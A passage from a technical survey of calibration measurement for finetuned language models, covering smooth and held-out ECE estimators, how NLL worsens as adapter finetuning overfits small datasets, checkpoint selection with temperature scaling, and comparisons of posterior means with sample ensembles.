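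smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/N) Σₙ K(t, fₙ)(yₙ − fₙ)| dt

Here fₙ is the confidence of answer n, and yₙ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. Any part of the bell curve below 0 or above 1 folds back into the range from 0 to 1. A small change in confidence can have only a small effect on the result, whereas in binned ECE it can move an answer into a different bin.

The width σ corresponds to the bin width, but the user doesn't choose it. Widening the curve never increases the error, so smECE(σ) equals σ at exactly one width, which a binary search can find. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the resulting measure lies between half of a model's distance from calibration and twice the square root of that distance. The distance is roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated.

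These guarantees don't remove the effect of a small test set. Under the same assumptions that gave 8.2 points for 299 questions, a calibrated model would have a smooth ECE of about 5 points. Błasiok and Nakkiran also recommend ordinary bins when a model uses only a few different probabilities, which often happens when language models write out their confidence as a number. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each of six models gave one of its three most common values in 78% to 92% of its answers. Probabilities calculated from logits don't have this problem.

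*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies smooth ECE to language models with a fixed width of 0.05. The fixed width makes the results easier to compare with binned ones but weakens the guarantees. Lane points out that another kernel measure has the same name, so a paper that uses smooth ECE should also define it.

### Testing a correction on held-out questions

Ordinary ECE uses the same answers to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap between accuracy and confidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps. It divides the test set into five parts and uses four to fit a rule that predicts accuracy from confidence. On the fifth, it uses only the direction in which the rule would move each answer's confidence. An answer's residual is its correctness (1 or 0) minus its confidence. The answer contributes this residual if the rule would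 raise its confidence, and the negative of the residual if the rule would lower it. The method repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the contributions.

If a model is calibrated, the directions learned from four parts don't help on the fifth, and the contributions average about zero. If it is overconfident at some level, the rule lowers confidence there and the contributions tend to be positive. Mistakes in the rule can only reduce the expected estimate, so V-ECE tends to be too low, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. The same procedure also estimates overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

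Berta, Braun and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on 176 two-class models, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in how accurately it estimated the error, and estimators that fit and measure on the same data were better at ranking models by calibration error.

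Equal-count bins may therefore be enough for a paper that only compares methods. However, the models in this study classified rows of tables, and the smallest test set had 915 items, three times as many as ARC-Challenge. Many of the models were also already well calibrated, unlike ordinary finetuned adapters.

### When annotators disagree

All these estimators take the label as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that this makes ECE misleading on questions without a single right answer. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people read a short text and judged whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The dataset's creators chose items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. In one item, the text describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the statement is that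 she is sewing. The votes were 35 for correct, 34 for incorrect and 31 for neither.

Baan and colleagues imagine an oracle that reports these vote shares as its probabilities. It would describe human opinion perfectly, but the usual label is the majority vote, which the oracle always gets right. Its accuracy is therefore 100%, while its confidence on this item is only 0.35, and ECE treats it as badly underconfident. They compared it with the language model RoBERTa, finetuned on similar items:

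| | Accuracy | ECE | Average distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling nearly eliminates RoBERTa's ECE but barely brings its predictions closer to the votes. It leaves fewer very large errors, but also fewer items on which the model matches the votes almost exactly. The scaled model's ECE of 0.03 is a best case, because the temperature was chosen on the test set.

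The last column shows DistCE, their main replacement for ECE. For each item, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. They add two simpler measures, the difference in entropy and how often the model ranks all the options in the same order as the voters. All three work without bins but require many votes per item, which most datasets lack. With a single label, DistCE is 1 minus the model's probability for that label, so a model would minimise its expected value by assigning a probability of 1 to the most likely label.

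Both IVON adapter papers by Cong and colleagues cite this work to explain why they report other metrics. The 2024 paper adds NLL and the Brier score because ECE can be unreliable, and the 2025 paper adds NLL because ECE may be unreliable when annotators disagree. But NLL and the Brier score have the same problem if the label is a majority vote. On the loom item, the oracle has an NLL of 1.05 and a Brier score of 0.63. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 scores better, with an NLL of 0.01 and a Brier score close to zero, although it misrepresents a nearly even split.

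If the label were instead one randomly chosen person's vote, the oracle would get the best expected NLL and Brier score, because both are proper scoring rules. It would also be calibrated, since an answer with 35% of the votes would match the label 35% of the time. So disagreement is a problem for all three metrics in the first case but for none of them here.

Scoring against all the votes would help, for example by averaging NLL over the 100 labels. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) does something similar for medical data, with estimators that use several annotators' labels per item and subtract the sampling bias. The objection is probably minor for the six adapter datasets, because most of their questions have an agreed answer. A better reason to add NLL and the Brier score is that they are simple averages over questions, so they need no bins, and a small test set makes them noisy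 but doesn't bias them upwards.

### What to report with an ECE value

The minimum to report with an ECE value is the number of bins, their type and the number of test questions, since without them a reader can't judge how much of the value could be due to chance. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) goes further and reports equal-width, equal-count and smooth estimates side by side. If the ranking of methods changes between these estimates, the methods are too close to rank reliably.

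Confidence intervals for ECE should account for the choice of test questions as well as variation between training runs. Cong and colleagues' 2025 paper reports an ECE of 25.4 points for ordinary finetuning on ARC-Challenge, with a standard error of 0.6 based on five runs on the same 299 questions. At an accuracy of 72.5%, sampling 299 questions gives accuracy a standard error of 2.6 points. When an adapter is this overconfident, its ECE is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the standard error of its ECE is also about 2.6 points, more than four times the reported 0.6. The problem is worse in the 2025 paper by Samplawski and colleagues, which reports the spread over eight training seeds and includes two test sets of only about 100 questions.

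Intervals over questions usually come from the bootstrap, which draws new test sets of the same size from the original with replacement. When comparing two methods, both should be scored on the same resampled questions, because much of the chance variation then cancels. Resampling also adds chance error to the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a well-calibrated model, this makes the resampled values of binned ECE average about 1.4 times the original, so an interval taken directly from them is too high. *Calibration without Ground Truth*, which uses 1,000 resamples for smooth ECE, warns that such intervals need not contain the original estimate.

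ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it needs to be reported with a signed measure. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports average confidence minus accuracy, which needs no bins and is as likely to be lowered by chance as raised by it. If the size of this gap is close to ECE, the model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident at almost every confidence level, and temperature scaling may fix most of the problem. If the gap is much smaller than ECE, either errors in opposite directions are cancelling or much of the ECE is due to chance.

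## Training runs: accuracy holds or rises while likelihood worsens

As a model trains on a small dataset, its accuracy on new questions often levels off or keeps rising slowly while its NLL on the same questions gets much worse. Guo and colleagues described this in image classifiers in 2017. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 500 passes through the data. When they lowered the learning rate halfway through, error and NLL on the test images both dropped. NLL then climbed again, a sign of overfitting, even as the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

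Adapter finetuning produces the same pattern in a more extreme form, because the datasets are smaller and the pretrained model can fit them quickly.

### Why logits keep growing

Suppose a model answers all its training questions correctly and 80% of the test questions. Every question has two options, and every answer, right or wrong, has the same gap g between the two logits. A right answer costs ln(1 + exp(−g)) in NLL, and a wrong one costs exactly g more. With an error rate of e, the NLL on the test set is therefore

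NLL = ln(1 + exp(−g)) + e × g

The training loss is the first term alone, because e is zero on the training questions.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 80% | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 80% | 0.20 | 2.40 |

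Throughout the table, the training loss falls as the gap widens, so minimizing the loss keeps widening the gap. On the test set, a wider gap makes the model more confident in each of its mistakes. ECE hardly changes beyond a gap of 4, but NLL keeps rising by 0.2 per unit.

The optimiser also affects how fast the gap g grows. With plain gradient descent, growth would slow sharply, because the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(−g). In a model with a single weight, going from a gap of 5 to 10 would take about 140 times as many steps as reaching 5. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its steps stay about as large when the gradients become tiny, and the gap can keep growing until the learning rate falls or training ends.

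The formula also helps interpret published results. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its right answers add almost nothing to NLL, so its NLL per mistake (NLL divided by the error rate) is roughly the average logit gap on the answers it gets wrong. For comparison, a calibrated two-option model with the same confidence in every answer has an NLL per mistake of 2.0 at 70% accuracy and 3.3 at 90%.

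### Llama 2 7B after 5,000 steps

Yang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps of four questions each, with a learning rate of 0.00005 that declined linearly and no weight decay. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and tested it on the evaluation questions. Their curves show NLL becoming very large as ordinary finetuning proceeds. The values at 5,000 steps are below, with ECE in points and the datasets in order of repetition:

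| Dataset | Passes through the training set | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | NLL from guessing | NLL per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 31 | 67.4% | 31.2 | 3.15 | 0.69 | 9.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18 | 66.3% | 31.0 | 3.28 | 1.39 | 9.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 9 | 84.7% | 13.4 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 8.2 |
| WinoGrande-M | 8 | 73.4% | 23.0 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 5.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 78.7% | 16.1 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 4.6 |
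| BoolQ | 2 | 86.1% | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 2.5 |

NLL per mistake falls steadily as repetition falls. On WinoGrande-S and ARC-Challenge, the model gives the correct option a probability of about 1 in 16,000 on a typical mistake. On BoolQ, NLL per mistake is within the range of a calibrated model. Accuracy doesn't explain this order, since ARC-Easy and BoolQ have similar accuracy but NLL per mistake is more than three times as high on ARC-Easy.

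Cong and colleagues report an even more extreme case in their 2024 paper. After ordinary finetuning with AdamW on WinoGrande-S, Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 66.5%, an ECE of 32.8 points and an NLL of 4.19, about six times the value for guessing. The ECE is only 0.7 points below the 33.5% error rate, as expected of a model that is nearly certain of every answer. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is 99.3%. Dividing the NLL by the error rate gives 12.5 per mistake, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 270,000 for the correct option.

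The two experiments used the same model and dataset, and their accuracies differ by less than one point. Their ECEs differ by 1.6 points, but their NLLs differ by more than 1, probably because a training detail, such as the learning rate, changed how far the logits grew. An NLL this high is therefore a poor basis for comparing results between papers, although it reliably shows that the model's mistakes are extremely confident.

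### Twenty passes and strong weight decay

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained adapters for the original LLaMA 13B for 20 passes through each of six datasets. Two of the datasets were exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. One had 411 questions on science and technology, and the other had 397 on social science. NLL rose sharply on both during training, and averaging the predictions of five adapters didn't prevent this. The ensemble answered 41% of the science questions correctly, but its NLL on them was 4.04, nearly three times the 1.39 from giving all four answers equal probability. The five adapters' average NLL must be at least as high, because an ensemble's NLL can't exceed the average of its members.

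What did prevent the rise was weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. For the adapter matrix B, the AdamW update is

B ← B − γ(g + λB)

where γ is the learning rate, g is the rescaled gradient and λ sets the strength of the decay. The default λ of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence, and the arithmetic shows why. With a γ of 0.00005, it shrinks B by only 0.05% over 1,000 steps, which is about as long as the MMLU runs lasted. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph used values from 100 to 1,000 instead. At 1,000, B shrinks by 5% per step. The entries of the rescaled gradient are rarely much larger than 1, so an entry of B can't settle far above 0.001. Without decay, 1,000 steps could carry it to 0.05. Strong decay therefore limits how large the adapter's contribution to the logits can become.

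The limit usually lowered accuracy somewhat. Applying the decay only to A left NLL high, probably because B could grow to compensate, and applying it to both matrices caused large drops in accuracy. Stopping after one, two or three passes also usually improved ECE. On the MMLU science questions it sometimes raised accuracy too, so some of the later training there was harmful by every measure.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, found that Mistral 7B's validation loss rose during finetuning with little drop in accuracy, so the effect is not limited to the Llama models.

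### Six datasets before and after finetuning

These experiments measure models during or after training, but they don't show whether finetuning left NLL worse than at the start. Samplawski and colleagues report accuracy and NLL before and after ordinary finetuning. The finetuned values match those of their eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, including a version that accepts images. All runs lasted the usual 5,000 steps, and the results are averages over four runs.

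Four of the datasets are new to this comparison. SLAKE consists of yes/no questions about medical scans, such as whether a scan shows the liver. MathVerse contains math problems that depend on a diagram. In Circuit Logic, the model works out whether a randomly generated circuit outputs true or false, and in SymbolicRegressionQA it picks the formula that produced a plotted curve.

| Dataset | Training questions | Passes | Accuracy, before → after | NLL, before → after | NLL per mistake, before → after |
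|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 640 | 31 | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.656 → 2.614 | 3.4 → 10.9 |
| SLAKE | 1,681 | 12 | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.778 → 0.980 | 3.7 → 9.1 |
| MathVerse | 1,465 | 14 | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.749 → 4.757 | 3.5 → 9.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 91.2% → 91.8% | 0.947 → 0.833 | 10.8 → 10.2 |
| Circuit Logic | 10,000 | 2 | 38.7% → 84.2% | 2.007 → 0.294 | 3.3 → 1.9 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 10,000 | 2 | 67.3% → 96.6% | 1.918 → 0.092 | 5.9 → 2.7 |

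On WinoGrande-S, finetuning halved the number of mistakes but more than tripled the NLL per mistake, so total NLL rose by 58%. On SLAKE, mistakes also fell by about half, but the NLL per mistake went up by a factor of 2.5, and total NLL rose by 0.20. The evidence from SLAKE is weaker because it has only 358 test questions, and question sampling alone gives the finetuned model's NLL a standard error of about 0.15.

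Accuracy on MathVerse rose by 1.1 points, well within the spread of 3.1 points between runs, so the model became far more certain without becoming measurably more accurate. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 91.2% both before and after finetuning. NLL on ARC-Challenge improved slightly, but the model was already extremely confident in its wrong answers before finetuning.

Accuracy and NLL both improved by a wide margin on Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA. NLL improved partly because it started out poor. Before finetuning, the model's NLL was worse than guessing on every dataset except ARC-Challenge, and its accuracy on Circuit Logic was below the 50% expected from guessing. But the final values are good in their own right. If the finetuned model gave every Circuit Logic answer a confidence of 0.842, matching its accuracy, its NLL would be 0.436. Its actual NLL is 0.294, so its confidence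 helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What separates the two outcomes

Room for improvement in accuracy isn't enough to keep NLL from rising. Accuracy on WinoGrande-S rose 25 points, nearly as much as the 29 points on SymbolicRegressionQA, but its NLL still got worse. The clearest difference in the table is the amount of training data. The model saw each question about twice in the two datasets where NLL clearly improved, and at least 12 times in the other four.

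The six datasets differ in many other ways, but Samplawski and colleagues also trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four sizes of WinoGrande, keeping the evaluation questions and the number of training steps the same.

| Training questions | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score | NLL per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 125 | 71.7% | 26.4 | 3.030 | 0.537 | 10.7 |
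| 640 | 31 | 76.0% | 22.7 | 2.614 | 0.459 | 10.9 |
| 2,558 | 8 | 81.3% | 17.0 | 1.415 | 0.350 | 7.6 |
| 10,234 | 2 | 85.9% | 5.3 | 0.362 | 0.214 | 2.6 |

Before finetuning, the model had an accuracy of 51.1% and an NLL of 1.656. Finetuning on any of the four training sets raised accuracy substantially, but NLL got worse with the two smallest sets and better with the two largest. This is the best evidence that the size of the training set can determine whether NLL improves or worsens, since the task and the test are the same throughout.

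The Brier score and NLL again disagree. With 640 training questions, the model's Brier score is slightly better than the 0.5 from guessing, but its NLL is almost four times the guessing value.

Because the number of steps was fixed, a larger training set also meant fewer repetitions. The experiment can't show whether NLL improved because the model saw more questions or because it saw each one less often. Training on the 640 questions for about 310 steps, or two passes, would help to separate the two. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's results offer a partial check because they trained for 20 passes on every dataset. Their ensembles' NLL per mistake was 6.8 on both MMLU subsets (about 400 training questions each), 3.9 on OpenBookQA (4,957) and 3.4 on CommonsenseQA (8,741). This suggests that more questions help even when repetition is equal. However, the order isn't perfect (ARC-Easy, with 2,249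 questions, had 6.6), the datasets differ in difficulty, and the larger ones also had at least five times as many training steps.

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but they are no less confident in the mistakes they make. On WinoGrande-S, accuracy rose from 57.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 78.6% for the largest, with 14 billion. ECE fell from 40.1 to 20.1 points and NLL from 3.98 to 2.07. Samplawski and colleagues report a similar trend on OpenBookQA and describe the larger models as more accurate and better calibrated. On WinoGrande-S, though, ECE was between 93% and 95% of the error rate at all five sizes, and NLL per mistake stayed between 9 and 11. Nearly all of the improvement in ECE therefore came from higher accuracy.

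Larger logits lower the training loss only if the model answers most of its training questions correctly, so a model that can't fit those questions should avoid the problem. The smallest Qwen3 model seems to be an example. After eight passes through the 2,558 questions of WinoGrande-M, its NLL per mistake was 2.3, compared with 7.2 for the largest model. But its accuracy was only 57.6%, so it had learned little, and making less confident mistakes is hardly an advantage. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the training questions, which would test this explanation directly.

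### Choosing when to stop

If NLL rises while accuracy holds, the best checkpoint depends on the criterion. Three invented checkpoints from one run on two-option questions show how far the criteria can diverge:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | NLL | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.70 throughout | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Middle | 78% (92% on one half, 64% on the other) | 0.999 and 0.85 | 0.670 | 0.466 |
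| Late | 79% | 0.999 throughout | 1.451 | 0.514 |

The late checkpoint has the highest accuracy and the early one has the lowest NLL. The middle checkpoint has the lowest NLL after temperature scaling. It separates reliable answers from unreliable ones and is only one point less accurate than the late checkpoint, so it is the better choice for someone who will recalibrate the model. Someone with no labelled questions to spare for recalibration would get the best probabilities from the early checkpoint, but would lose eight or nine points of accuracy.

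Berta and colleagues recommend the third criterion in *Rethinking Early Stopping: Refine, Then Calibrate*. At the lowest NLL, the slopes of its calibration and refinement parts cancel, so unless both are flat there, one is still falling while the other rises. In finetuning, calibration can get worse while the model is still learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Stopping at the lowest NLL then gives up further gains in refinement to protect calibration, which temperature scaling could have repaired afterwards.

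Their procedure adds one small step to ordinary early stopping:

1. At each checkpoint, calculate the logits for the validation questions.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on those questions, and record that NLL.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded value.
4. Use that checkpoint with its temperature.

This adds very little computation, since each fit adjusts only one number. Berta and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and on tabular data, using both boosted decision trees and neural networks for the latter. It generally led to a lower final loss than stopping by the ordinary validation loss. They also analysed regularised logistic regression, a much simpler model, and found that the best amount of regularisation for calibration usually isn't the best for refinement, so the conflict is not limited to large networks or long training runs.

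Yang and colleagues tested stopping by accuracy when training adapters. They set aside 20% of the training questions for validation, trained on the rest and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. The table compares this checkpoint's NLL with that of the earlier run, which used all the training questions and stopped at 5,000 steps.

| Dataset | Accuracy: 5,000 steps | Accuracy: best validation accuracy | NLL: 5,000 steps | NLL: best validation accuracy | NLL: same checkpoint, temperature-scaled |
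|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 67.4% | 67.0% | 3.15 | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3% | 64.9% | 3.28 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7% | 85.2% | 1.26 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| WinoGrande-M | 73.4% | 73.7% | 1.51 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 77.7% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| BoolQ | 86.1% | 85.8% | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to NLL in these runs. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy left NLL at about four times the value for guessing on WinoGrande-S. On WinoGrande-M, it gave a much worse NLL than stopping at 5,000 steps, though accuracy hardly differed between the two runs. Accuracy is also a noisy criterion on small validation sets. With the 128 questions held out from WinoGrande-S, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of about four points, so chance can easily determine which checkpoint is selected.

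Temperature scaling removed most of the damage on the datasets with the highest NLL. These results are not a test of Berta and colleagues' full advice, because the checkpoint was still the one with the best accuracy, and another might have scored better after scaling.

The WinoGrande results also show that relying on recalibration is risky. On WinoGrande-S, NLL after scaling was 0.68, barely better than guessing, and ECE was still 12.8 points. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.67 would have achieved an NLL of 0.63. The small validation set can't fully explain the poor calibration, because Samplawski and colleagues fitted their temperatures on 30,164 questions and still had an ECE of 12.6 points on WinoGrande-S. With the largest training set, scaling raised NLL slightly, from 0.362 to 0.369.

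A likely reason is that both teams took their WinoGrande validation questions from training data, which may be easier than the evaluation questions. The fitted temperature would then be too low for the evaluation questions. Refining first and calibrating afterwards uses the validation set to choose both the checkpoint and the temperature, so the validation questions need to resemble those the model will be used on.

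## Experiments comparing the posterior mean with sample ensembles

In all the experiments below, averaging predictions over ten posterior samples gave a better average ECE and NLL than the posterior-mean model. The effect on average accuracy ranged from a small gain to a loss of 1.7 points. In each comparison, the mean and the samples come from the same finetuning runs, so differences in training can't explain these results.

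### Average results

Wang and colleagues used BLoB to finetune Llama 2 7B on the six usual datasets, with three random seeds for each. They tested the posterior mean, which they write as N=0, and ensembles of five and ten samples. On WinoGrande-S, they found (ECE is in points throughout):

| Samples | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (posterior mean) | 70.9% | 20.6 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 66.3% | 10.9 | 0.68 |
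| 10 | 69.1% | 9.4 | 0.63 |

Compared with the posterior mean, an ensemble of five samples nearly halved ECE but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. With ten samples, accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with five. Accuracy falls and then rises because sampling adds random noise to the weights, which the posterior mean doesn't have, and each extra sample averages some of that noise out. Ten samples were more accurate than five on every dataset except OpenBookQA.

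In their 2024 paper, Cong and colleagues made the same comparison for IVON, also with Llama 2 7B and three runs. Their results include a second pair, SWAG and its posterior mean, which they call SWA. In 2025, Cong and colleagues tested IVON and BLoB on Llama 3.2 3B with five runs. They used eight questions per training step instead of four, so the model saw each question twice as often. The averages over the six datasets are:

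| Method and model | Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, Llama 2 7B | Mean | 78.7% | 12.1 | 0.69 | – |
| | 10 samples | 77.6% | 5.1 | 0.53 | – |
| SWA and SWAG, Llama 2 7B | Mean | 77.2% | 13.1 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| | 10 samples | 77.2% | 8.1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| IVON, Llama 2 7B | Mean | 78.9% | 17.2 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| | 10 samples | 77.8% | 10.6 | 1.11 | 0.35 |
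| BLoB, Llama 3.2 3B | Mean | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 | – |
| | 10 samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 | – |
| IVON, Llama 3.2 3B | Mean | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 | – |
| | 10 samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 | – |

The 2024 IVON paper reports an average Brier score of 0.40 for the posterior mean, but the six individual values average 0.38. Sampling therefore improves the average score by about 0.03, not 0.05.

SWAG shows that sampling doesn't have to lower accuracy, and so does an experiment by Wang and colleagues with RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on five text classification tasks. Ten BLoB samples lowered average ECE from 11.2 to 7.2 and NLL from 0.53 to 0.48, while accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.0%. When they trained Llama 2 7B for five passes through each dataset instead of 5,000 steps, BLoB sampling lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, and ECE still fell from 12.6 to 7.0.

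### Where sampling costs accuracy

IVON's average drop of 1.1 points on Llama 2 7B comes almost entirely from the two ARC datasets. Each cell below gives the posterior mean first and the ten-sample ensemble second. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Estimated average confidence |
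|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande-S | 72.1% → 72.2% | 27.5 → 21.8 | 3.50 → 2.25 | 99.6% → 94.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.9% → 66.3% | 25.8 → 10.7 | 1.97 → 1.00 | 95.7% → 77.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 87.5% → 85.7% | 10.1 → 3.6 | 0.69 → 0.40 | 97.6% → 89.3% |
| WinoGrande-M | 76.6% → 76.4% | 23.0 → 21.4 | 2.43 → 2.16 | 99.6% → 97.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 80.9% → 80.4% | 11.2 → 3.3 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 92.1% → 83.7% |
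| BoolQ | 86.1% → 85.7% | 5.6 → 2.6 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 91.7% → 88.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, sampling lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, or about 11 of the 299 questions, but halved NLL. The ensemble was far less confident in its wrong answers, and NLL per mistake fell from 6.5 to 3.0.

The 3.6-point loss is large compared with the variation between runs, since the standard errors are 0.7 points for the mean and 0.6 for the samples. But these standard errors don't include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, because every run uses the same ones. If exactly one of the two predictions is right on 10% of the questions, that choice alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.8 points. The loss is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

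On WinoGrande-S, by contrast, NLL fell by more than a third and accuracy didn't change. The ensemble's NLL of 2.25 is still more than three times that of uniform guessing, so sampling removed only part of the overconfidence.

The size of the accuracy loss seems to depend on how far sampling lowers confidence. BLoB and IVON each have two sets of results on the six datasets, which gives 24 comparisons of the posterior mean with a sample ensemble. In six of these, estimated confidence fell by more than 11 points and accuracy fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points. Accuracy fell by more than one point in only three of the other 18.

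The type of question doesn't explain the accuracy losses nearly as well. On Llama 3.2 3B, sampling reduced BLoB's accuracy most on WinoGrande, where it had barely reduced IVON's accuracy on Llama 2 7B. BLoB's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.4% on WinoGrande-S and from 76.5% to 73.1% on WinoGrande-M.

Sampling also raised ECE in one case that isn't visible in the averages, from 2.1 to 3.8 on BoolQ with BLoB on Llama 3.2 3B. The posterior mean was already close to calibrated there, so averaging over samples probably made the model underconfident. The paper doesn't report average confidence, which would confirm or rule this out.

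### Why IVON has a worse NLL on WinoGrande-M

On WinoGrande-M, IVON's posterior mean beats ordinary finetuning with AdamW on three metrics and loses on the fourth:

| Llama 2 7B on WinoGrande-M | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL | NLL per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 73.5% | 25.3 | 0.51 | 2.03 | 7.7 |
| IVON, mean | 76.6% | 23.0 | 0.46 | 2.43 | 10.4 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 76.4% | 21.4 | 0.44 | 2.16 | 9.2 |

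The standard errors of the two NLLs in the first two rows are 0.06 and 0.04, so variation between runs can't explain the gap.

IVON's posterior mean makes about 40 fewer mistakes than AdamW on the 1,267 questions, but its mistakes are more extreme. On a typical mistake, it gives the correct option a probability of about 1 in 32,000, compared with 1 in 2,100 for AdamW. If its NLL per mistake had been the same as AdamW's, its overall NLL would have been 1.79. As with the hypothetical models A and B, the more extreme mistakes outweigh the higher accuracy in NLL but not in the Brier score.

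ECE is also misleading here. IVON's ECE is 2.3 points lower than AdamW's, but its error rate is 3.1 points lower. If both models are overconfident at every level, average confidence is 99.6% for IVON and 98.8% for AdamW, so IVON's lower ECE comes from higher accuracy, not more cautious probabilities.

On WinoGrande-S, IVON's posterior mean improves NLL from 4.19 to 3.50, but the same calculation gives an NLL per mistake of 12.5 for both methods, so the whole improvement comes from making fewer mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, IVON lowers NLL per mistake from 11.1 to 6.5, so training with noise made the model's mistakes less extreme there.

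Sampling doesn't fix the poor NLL on WinoGrande-M because the samples' predictions hardly differ. Estimated confidence falls by only 1.8 points, and the ensemble's NLL is still worse than AdamW's. The problem didn't recur on Llama 3.2 3B, where the IVON ensemble had an NLL of 0.73 on this dataset and AdamW had 1.75. Too much changed between the two studies to identify the cause.

### Too few samples or too wide a posterior

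In 2024, Cong and colleagues suggested that ten samples may be too few, and pointed to image-classification experiments in which more IVON samples improved performance. Another possible explanation is that the posterior is too wide, so many of the sampled models are poor. The two explanations are related because a wider posterior needs more samples.

On a two-option question, a posterior-mean model with a logit gap of 1 has a confidence of 73%. If the gap varies between samples as a Gaussian around 1 with a standard deviation of 3, an ensemble of infinitely many samples would choose the same answer as the posterior-mean model. With a limited number of samples, the average probability of that answer can fall below 0.5 by chance. This happens about 23% of the time with five samples, 15% with ten and 0.1% with a hundred. If the standard deviation were 1, it would happen only about 0.1% of the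 time with ten samples.

These reversals affect the questions on which the posterior mean is least confident, but they still reduce accuracy as long as it answers those questions correctly more often than not. They also explain why accuracy can recover as samples are added. In the original BLoB results, accuracy was on average 2.2 points lower than the posterior mean's with five samples and 1.1 points lower with ten, so doubling the number of samples halved the loss. If the loss kept shrinking at this rate, a large ensemble would be about as accurate as the posterior mean. However, two sample counts and three seeds are weak evidence for this trend, and a real network isn't linear in its weights, so even an infinite ensemble could choose different answers.

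Wang and colleagues also varied the width by training BLoB on WinoGrande-S with prior standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.25, changing the learning rate of the penalty in proportion. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, as we would expect from the example if the number of samples stays at ten. But training with a different prior also changes the posterior mean, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

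A better test would keep the mean fixed and change only the noise around it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, provide one. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B with BLoB, using three seeds and five passes through each dataset. They then discarded the standard deviations that BLoB had learned and replaced them with noise from a method of their own. The averages over the six datasets are:

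| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB's posterior mean | 85.6% | 9.1 | 0.49 |
| 10 samples with BLoB's noise | 84.9% | 4.6 | 0.39 |
| 10 samples with the replacement noise | 85.8% | 4.4 | 0.39 |

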